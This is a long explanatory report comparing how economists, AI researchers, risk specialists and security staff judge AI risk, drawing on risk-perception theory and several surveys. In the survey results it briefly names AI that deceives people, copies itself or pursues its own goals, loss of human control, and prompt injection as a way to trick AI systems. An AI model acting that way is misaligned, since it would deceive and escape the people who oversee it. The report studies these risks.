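# Why Professions Judge AI Risk Differently, and What That Means for Safety Spending

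## What is risk perception, and what makes a profession a community?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. That same month, hundreds of economists also called for urgent action on AI, but they were worried about the economy and jobs, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

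Risk perception is a person's or a group's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is. It differs from the harm's measured frequency, which is available for car crashes but not for an event that has never happened. Psychologists and anthropologists began to study risk perception in earnest in the 1970s and 1980s, and most of what they learned concerns nuclear power, chemicals and pollution. Some of it carries over to AI, but the term "AI risk" covers several hazards. Duncan Weldon's column for the Clark Center Forum, an economics forum, *AI Risks* (2026), deals briefly with extinction and mostly with overvalued shares and what the AI building boom could do to the wider economy.

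### Risk as a formula and risk as a judgment

Engineers and regulators often treat risk as the probability that people are exposed to a harm multiplied by the harm's magnitude, which the review *Cultural Theory and Risk* gives as R = P × M. By this formula, a chemical leak with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 2,000 people carries the same risk as an accident certain to kill two, because both have two expected deaths. An agency can use the formula to compare different hazards on one scale and deal with the largest first. Ranking hazards this way is itself a moral choice, though people who use the formula rarely say so.

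Multiplying a harm's probability by its size can hide how large the harm would be if it happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 leading economists put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14% on average. In that scenario, they expected the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. Multiplying 14% by 10 million gives an expected loss of 1.4 million jobs, before counting any losses under slower progress. But the loss would be 10 million jobs if the rapid scenario happened and some other number if it didn't. The economists and the 52 AI experts in the same survey also gave nearly identical odds, 61% and 62%, to moderate or rapid progress. At least among those surveyed, the two groups' differences probably don't come from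 different views of how capable AI will be in 2030.

Ordinary judgments of risk depart much further from the formula. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of West Nile virus, which frightened people in some areas because it was new and in the news, while particulate air pollution worried them less than scientists thought it should, because it is chronic and few people think about it. Similarly, Slovic (2012) reported in *The perception gap* that the American public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays and radon gas as much lower ones, while most radiation experts lean the other way on both.

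Some of this is surely error, but the formula leaves out whether people chose the exposure, whether the people exposed also get the benefit, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A sensible person might care about each of those.

### The psychometric approach

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues including Baruch Fischhoff tried to measure what people respond to when they judge risk. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described the work as a study of the judgments people make when asked to characterize and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies. In their method, known as the psychometric approach, participants score a long list of hazards for riskiness, then score each one on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, how well science understands the hazard, and how many people it could kill at once. The researchers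 average the scores and use factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which ratings rise and fall together, to reduce the qualities to a smaller set of factors.

Two factors account for most of the differences in how people perceive hazards. "Dread" covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of harms and benefits. "Unknown" covers how new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood a hazard is. Average judged risk rises steeply with dread and less reliably with the unknown factor. Nuclear reactors score high on both and bicycles low on both. AI is probably closer to reactors. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability.

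When researchers average across participants, though, personal differences cancel out, leaving the differences between hazards, which the two factors predict well. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, in Times Higher Education, reports that for individuals the model explains only about 20% of the variance (the share of the differences between answers that it accounts for) in how risky people judge a hazard to be, and perhaps 15% in how much risk they will tolerate. So the model is good at explaining why a population fears reactors more than bicycles, but much weaker at explaining why two people disagree about reactors, or why an economist and a safety researcher disagree about AI.

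Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of this research, also disputed the accepted view that dread and novelty sway the public while experts judge risk objectively. He argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that this view came from a misleading method. If he is right, professional judgments of risk need explaining as much as the public's do.

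### Cultural theory and cultural cognition

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that disputes about risk are really disputes about how society should be run. Their cultural theory, which Kahan explains at length in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, places ways of life on two axes. "Group" is how far people depend on one another and act together, and "grid" is how far rank and role determine what a person may do. According to the theory, people notice the dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike and overlook the dangers that come with their own.

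Pollution was the standard example. Individualists and hierarchists were both expected to play it down, individualists because taking it seriously leads to limits on commerce, and hierarchists because alarm about it implies that the people in charge have failed. Egalitarians with strong group ties were expected to believe the alarm easily because they already regard industry as a source of injustice.

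Testing this required a way to measure worldviews. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, built separate questionnaire scales for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism, but later researchers found that answers to questions within a scale often correlated weakly. One person could also score high on rival scales, leaving the theory with no prediction about that person. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and collaborators replaced the scales with two continuous ones, hierarchy to egalitarianism and individualism to communitarianism, which give each person a single position. Their version, called cultural cognition, also drops the original theory's awkward claim that people hold beliefs because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Kahan looks for the cause in ordinary psychological processes, many of which Slovic's school had studied.

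The main complaint against cultural theory is that it explains very little. Earlier studies, mostly European, had found that it explained about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) tested whether Dake's original American scales explained more of the variance among Americans. The participants, 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California, rated 36 concerns about society from "no problem at all" to "a very extreme problem", and 51 risks on a scale from 0 to 100.

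| Predictors | Variance explained in concerns | Variance explained in risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory scales | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Political attitudes | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Trust in officials | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction, and sensitivity to other risks or concerns | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| The same, plus the cultural theory scales | 39.5% | 48.7% |

Sensitivity here is the average score a person gave to all the other items. Much of a person's apparent view of one hazard is a habit of scoring everything high or low. After accounting for that habit, trust and dissatisfaction, the cultural scales explain less than one additional percentage point of the variation in risk ratings. Sjöberg concluded that the theory "simply is wrong".

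That claim goes further than a study of 141 churchgoers can support. Kahan's scales are more reliable than Dake's, but Sjöberg's calculation suggests that reliability was not the main problem, since correcting for it raises the explained variance only from 5% to 7%. A better reason for caution is an exception that Sjöberg reported. The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter used two ideological scales to explain more than 40% of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear plants, in a sample of elite groups that ranged from military leaders to liberal media figures. Sjöberg suspected that their measure of risk overlapped with political attitudes. Worldviews may also matter more when groups differ more than the members of one congregation do, and professions may well differ more.

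The same doubt about scoring habits applies to research on AI. Rafe and colleagues analyzed a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted them into four profiles, from "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) to "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%). People more concerned about AI also saw worse driving hazards in their own communities, which the researchers take as support for cultural theory. The same pattern would also appear if some people simply rated every problem as serious.

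### Likelihood, worry and acceptability

Someone who says that AI is "very risky" may mean that harm is likely, that they worry about it, or that it is unacceptable. Surveys often don't separate these meanings. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measures "risk awareness" by asking how concerned people are, from 1 to 5, about twelve kinds of risk, although a person can be fully aware of a risk without worrying about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures "perceived risk" as average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: one that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and three that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations. A person who strongly disagrees with the extinction statement (1) and strongly agrees with the other three (7 each) scores 5.5, the same as someone who answers 5, 5, 6 and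 6.

Sjöberg's table also shows a difference between likelihood and worry. Trust in officials explains 23.1% of the variance in concern but only 2.6% of the variance in rated risk, so people who distrust the authorities worry more without, on the whole, rating the hazards as much larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk by estimating probabilities, with a five-level scale to define how severe a harm was.

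Acceptability is the hardest of the three to explain. In *Risk Perception* (1998), a review of work on nuclear waste, Sjöberg found that theories that modestly explain how much risk people perceive explain even less about whether they accept it. Slovic's work on radiation suggests that people accept a risk more readily when they trust whoever manages the technology and benefit from it directly, which would help explain why patients agree to X-rays and towns refuse waste dumps. Two AI researchers can both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, yet one may think the possible cures for disease are worth the risk while the other wants development to stop. A survey that records only their probability estimates would miss this disagreement.

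Questions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity would not recover, need particularly careful wording. A 2023 survey, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The survey's wording is somewhat broader than the definition above because it would also cover a future in which people live comfortably under machines they can no longer overrule.

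### What binds a profession

A professional community is a set of people who share training, standards of evidence and responsibilities at work, even if they have different employers. Medicine is the clearest example. Doctors go through similar schools and supervised hospital training, they need a license, and patients they harm can sue them. Many hospitals also hold regular meetings where staff review deaths and complications to work out what went wrong. Law has its own versions of these practices, including decided cases that every student reads. Over years of such routines, people learn an occupational culture, meaning shared assumptions about what counts as danger, proof and good work. For example, doctors learn to distrust treatments that nobody has tried on patients, and security engineers learn to assume that somebody is already trying to break in.

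An employer influences people differently from a profession. It sets pay, deadlines, secrecy rules and priorities, and most of these end when the person leaves. A surgeon who changes hospitals keeps the training and the license, and a medical board can withdraw that license even if the hospital objects. In practice the two influences are hard to separate, and cultural theorists have argued over a version of this problem. Steve Rayner held that outlooks on risk belong to institutions, and that individuals "flit like butterflies from context to context", taking up the local view. Kahan thinks outlooks belong to people and stay fairly stable. To settle the question, Kahan proposed moving people at random between settings such as nuclear plants, universities and trading floors and seeing whether their views of risk changed. The assignment must be random because people choose workplaces that suit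 them, so a poll of nuclear engineers can't show whether the plant made them calm or calm people went to work there. Kahan knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

Machine-learning researchers, who design and study systems that learn from data, are a community in a looser sense. They share degrees, conferences and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), but no board licenses them or can bar them from practice.

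AI safety researchers are harder still to place, because many of them trained as machine-learning researchers and some work at the companies whose systems they worry about. They are set apart by the problem they work on. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field took formal shape from the mid-2010s around alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and later widened to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems. AI ethics formed alongside it, out of older research on the social effects of algorithms, and concentrates on harms that are already visible, such as biased decisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped the co-authors of 6,442 papers at twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations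 stayed inside one of the two fields, even though both fields publish at the same conferences.

The ties that hold the safety community together look quite unlike a license. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation in a community with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters a great deal morally). They also saw a danger of monoculture. Members of such a community may agree because the evidence is strong or because they have all read the same things, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

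### Safety investment and oversight

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that an organization spends on reducing the chance or size of harm from AI. It includes hiring people to attack a model before criminals do and setting aside processors for alignment experiments. It also includes holding back a release for a month of testing, which mostly takes time and may never appear in a budget. Safety investment is much narrower than what the financial press calls "AI investment". The roughly $800 billion that Clark Center Forum expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 mostly pays for building AI. Some spending is hard to classify, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two honest accountants could report very different totals for the same company.

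Oversight means that someone other than an AI system or its builder can check, correct or stop the system. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan after the software has read it, an auditor who examines a bank's lending model, and a regulator who can take a product off the market. A company's own test team does not count as oversight, however good it is, because it answers to the builder. Its work counts as safety investment. Overseers' powers vary widely. For example, an outside evaluator may be free to test a model and publish the results but unable to stop its release.

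## What does each profession worry about most?

Some surveys ask several professions the same questions, mostly about what AI will be able to do and how it will change the economy. Others ask one group which harms worry it. The answers aren't directly comparable because, as Sjöberg's results showed, people's worry about a risk can differ from their estimate of it. But they help show whether professions expect the same future and which harms each one foresees.

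### Do professions expect different futures?

The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Every month, panelists forecast outcomes that can be checked later, such as the share of American work hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, and explain their reasoning. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurately forecasting world events) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

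The four professions gave very similar forecasts in the first three rounds. The institute compared every pair of professions on each question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. These results don't support the popular picture of skeptical economists and excitable AI engineers. Modest differences could still exist, because with about 70 people per group, a test reliably detects only gaps of about half the usual spread of answers within a group or more.

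Individual panelists disagreed far more than professions did. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to account for half the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected a tenth. You can infer very little about how fast a panelist expects AI to improve from the fact that they are an economist.

One LEAP figure needs careful handling. The institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. (A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote has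 a much better than 55% chance of winning.)

In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The institute reported the experts' answers as one group, so the results don't show whether computer scientists and economists moved together.

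In the same round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The panelists' clearest worry was about personal life, as 68.4% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported that in the next round, in May and June, experts and superforecasters both thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. This is compatible with their optimism, because a technology can be beneficial overall and still cause serious harm.

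### What AI risk specialists fear

If professions expect roughly the same AI, their differences probably have more to do with which harms they have in mind. The fullest list of harms comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. The method aims to clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions without letting senior people sway the others. The 272 panelists gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and again in November, each time after seeing how the whole panel had answered and why. About four in five (214) completed all three rounds.

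The panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranged from risk staff at banks to researchers at the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Each member needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The 24 risks range from biased decisions and privacy leaks to environmental damage, job losses and AI that pursues its own goals.

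For each risk they knew about, panelists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was by 2030. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself), 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. When panelists assumed practical and affordable precautions instead, these figures fell to about 12%, 12% and 11%. No risk fell below 5%.

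"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A $100 billion loss by 2030 is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. The research team had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of these risks already cost more than that every year. So a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a 10% chance of mass death. The 18 risks also can't be treated as separate chances of disaster, since one event could count under several of them.

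Worry was much more scattered. All 272 panelists saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%
- concentration of power, 23.5%
- disinformation and influence campaigns, 22.1%
- loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6%

If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one. Only about twice that share chose the top risk, and almost three-quarters left it out. The risks also rank differently by severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth in concern but twentieth in severity, perhaps because everyone voted on concern while only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

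The published breakdown of the panel can't show whether panelists' disagreements follow professional lines, because it records their employers and the risks they say they understand, but not their disciplines. The public charts described in MIT's *Delphi findings* rank the risks for the panel as a whole. Of the 227 panelists with a recorded type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organizations, 12 in government and nine at companies building the most advanced AI. Nine people are too few to show whether those companies' staff have different views. The study is best read as a summary of the views of people who study AI risk for a living, whatever they trained in.

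### Who gets hurt and who should act

The panel agreed more about which groups are vulnerable or responsible than about the hazards themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable (a median of 4 or 5) to nearly every risk, but gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI, which can do many different jobs, scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. The companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data were the least vulnerable, at about 2.

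Panelists agreed most at the extremes. The study counted a rating as a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most panelists chose the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases it rated extremely vulnerable, but only 14% of those it rated moderately vulnerable.

Some panelists dissented. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for knife crime would only lead them to make blunt knives. More data won't resolve disagreements about responsibility, because they depend on how much blame people think a tool's maker deserves. The panel's disagreements about vulnerability, by contrast, are mostly about facts, such as which groups use AI and for what.

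### Economists, AI specialists and the future of work

Economists concentrate on who works and who gets paid. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published a working paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research) and 38 superforecasters. Participants spent about eight hours each forecasting economic outcomes, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

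Overall, the economists forecast growth of 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050, barely above the recent 2.4%. Many cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. If AI progressed rapidly, surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. In that case they also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71.2% in 2023, and workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45%. Existential risk came up in their written reasoning about rapid progress, as a possible drag on GDP.

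Under the same assumption, the AI specialists were more optimistic than the economists about output but more pessimistic about who would benefit from it. They expected growth of 5.3% a year by 2050, with workers getting only 40% of national income. They forecast a median household income of $95,000, which is $5,000 less than the economists did, and 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%.

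Heads of AI companies have gone further in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk, who leads xAI and Tesla, called a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 "about right". These remarks come from a few prominent people and can't replace a survey of executives, but they predict far more job loss than the economists did. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expected only 6% unemployment in 2030.

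Part of this gap arises because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the economists expected many people to stop looking.

The groups disagreed more sharply about remedies than about the forecasts. A federal job guarantee was supported by 13.7% of economists, compared with 34.6% of AI specialists and 57.1% of the public.

### Where the economists disagree

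Do economists disagree because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects? The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mainly about AI. The institute tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. If Y is an outcome such as growth and S is the scenario for AI progress, then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

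The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. The researchers then split each term into the uncertainty each forecaster expressed and the disagreement between forecasters, which gives four parts for each outcome.

| Source of the spread among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
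| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty, and the rest is disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI would affect the economy rather than how capable it will be. This contradicts Cunningham.

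The last row is so small because these economists expect AI's effects to be mild, which makes its pace matter little to them. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and rapid progress raised their median growth forecast for 2030 by only about 0.8 percentage points. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. For someone who thought rapid AI would bring growth of 30% a year, a figure that some economists have discussed, the same move would change expected growth by nearly four points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who expect an economic explosion.

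Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could also be disagreement about AI, because two people who assumed "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines. The researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and they dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the implied probabilities were inconsistent. Still, the written explanations suggest that most participants understood the scenarios in similar ways, which makes the main result fairly credible for this group.

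### Security staff and harm at work

Security staff describe much more ordinary dangers. The technology publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. In *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, Markovic (2026) reported that 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools as a main concern, and the same share named staff who trust unchecked AI output. Only a quarter named AI-written phishing emails, although 55% had encountered them in the past year. In *The State of AI Security*, Loukides (2026) argued that defenders will need new policies, budgets and habits of thought to benefit from AI.

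Loukides suspects that people worry less about phishing because they know it well. Employees get training on it, and filters catch many of the messages. That would fit Slovic's finding that unfamiliar hazards tend to seem riskier, but the survey's result on prompt injection doesn't fit. Just 11% worried about this attack, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to trick an AI system, even though it is new and hard to spot. Security staff may worry most about what they see colleagues doing. Over half said co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into AI tools the company hadn't approved. Where the company had a comprehensive AI policy, 17% called such use widespread, compared with 35% where the policy was basic.

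Both groups think about security, but the AI risk specialists on the Delphi panel most commonly worried about people using AI as a weapon, while security staff worried more about careless colleagues. Half of the security staff named misplaced trust in AI output, which the specialists ranked twentieth of 24 hazards for severity. Both groups may be right. The specialists were judging harm to the world over five years, on a scale where catastrophe starts at $100 billion. A leak that ruins one company would rank very low on that scale, but it would be the worst outcome for the person whose job is to protect it.

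Neither LEAP nor the Delphi study reports results for doctors or lawyers separately. The Delphi panel did consider health care, where its main worries about AI were privacy, discrimination and overreliance. One panelist gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors often use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The panelist asked whether the formula should be blamed for all the resulting deaths, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Doctors regularly make this kind of comparison when they choose between imperfect tests, but it rarely comes up in arguments about extinction, where there is no second-best treatment to compare.

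The table compares the groups. Its last column mixes stated worries with forecasts, because the economists' survey had no question about what worried participants most.

| Group | Source | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Weapons and cyberattacks, then concentration of power (stated) |
| Economists | Forecasting Research Institute | People leaving the workforce, and wealth moving to the richest (forecast) |
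| AI industry and policy staff | Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with higher unemployment and a smaller share of income for workers (forecast) |
| Security staff | Markovic | Data leaks and unchecked AI output (stated) |
| Some heads of AI companies | *Introducing LEAP* | Rapid, widespread job loss (public statements) |

The worries of economists and AI risk specialists overlap most clearly. The specialists name the concentration of power, and the economists forecast that a tenth of households will own 80% of the wealth, which is much the same trend in financial terms.

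### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

Some of the panels' forecasts about AI's abilities now look too low. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test was small, with 33% meaning five problems out of 15, but the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

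Another forecast, about longer tasks, was nearly overtaken before the survey ended. In April and May 2026, panelists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

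Faster progress may not change what economists fear, though. LEAP panelists who answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than participants in the economists' survey did, but the Forecasting Research Institute found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

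## How much of the gap comes from the survey question and the sample?

Surveys can make two groups look further apart than they are, so it is worth checking for this before attributing a disagreement to training or employers. AI researchers are a good test case because two large surveys of them, less than a year apart, seem to contradict each other. Hardly anyone in one survey named existential risk as their main worry, while more than a third in the other gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

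### Two surveys of one field

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

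The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) had their own categories. The team filed one answer, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", under "safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Adding existential risk to the three related categories gives at most 10.4%, about level with malicious use. But other categories could be merged too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of bad or careless use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Fear of losing control of AI was a minority concern in this survey, though perhaps three times as common as the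 3.4% figure suggests.

The other survey is the one whose 5% median appeared earlier. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The team told participants to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%.

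Each participant also answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, which didn't tell them to assume such machines would exist. All three asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Cause and period in the question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 51% |
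| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The middle row is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each question, and chance could explain why 51% answered 10% or more to one and 47% to the other. Because people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. The share of people above a threshold is a steadier figure to quote.

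### How both results can be true

Both surveys are right if, among 100 researchers, 38 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and three or four of those 38 name extinction as their single biggest worry and nobody else does. That requires only about one in eleven of the people who take the danger seriously to rank it first, or just over one in four with the broader 10.4% figure.

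Someone might give catastrophe a 10% chance over the next century, or about 1 in 1,000 per year if spread evenly, and also be 90% sure that fake videos will distort an election within a few years. That person could reasonably write "misinformation" in the box. The AI Impacts participants seem to have thought along these lines. When asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. So the two surveys' results look much more alike where their questions were similar.

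Holding both views is possible but may not be sensible. If risk is probability times magnitude, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. A researcher who believed the 10% and applied the formula would always name extinction. Perhaps researchers don't worry in proportion to expected deaths, or they had something milder than extinction in mind. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some participants mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and that the results don't show how much of the probability was for literal extinction.

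Respondents who answered 10% may not have meant exactly that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that the many answers above 10% would be hard to explain as mistakes. This is a good answer to the claim that people who say 5% really mean one in a million, but a weaker one if they mean 1%.

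### Who answers

The UCL paper reports a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts offered $50, sent repeated reminders and got responses from 15% of 18,459 working addresses.

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who answer think like the people who don't. Without that assumption, you can learn very little from the results. In the AI Impacts survey, about 1,030 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is 6% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have given at least 10%, to 91%, if all of them would have.

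*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much self-selection can change survey answers. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered almost the same extinction question as the AI researchers. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, had respondents choose a range instead of writing in a number, and used slightly different wording, but those differences probably explain much less of the gap than who was in the audience.

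The AI Impacts survey may have had a similar problem on a smaller scale. When Grace posted the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on a forum, one reader objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. Grace's evidence against a large effect is fairly strong. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them little or very little also gave a median of 5%.

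The team also looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who hadn't, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. Neither group's answers differed much from everyone else's. Researchers from Asia responded somewhat less often than average, and those who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate of risk.

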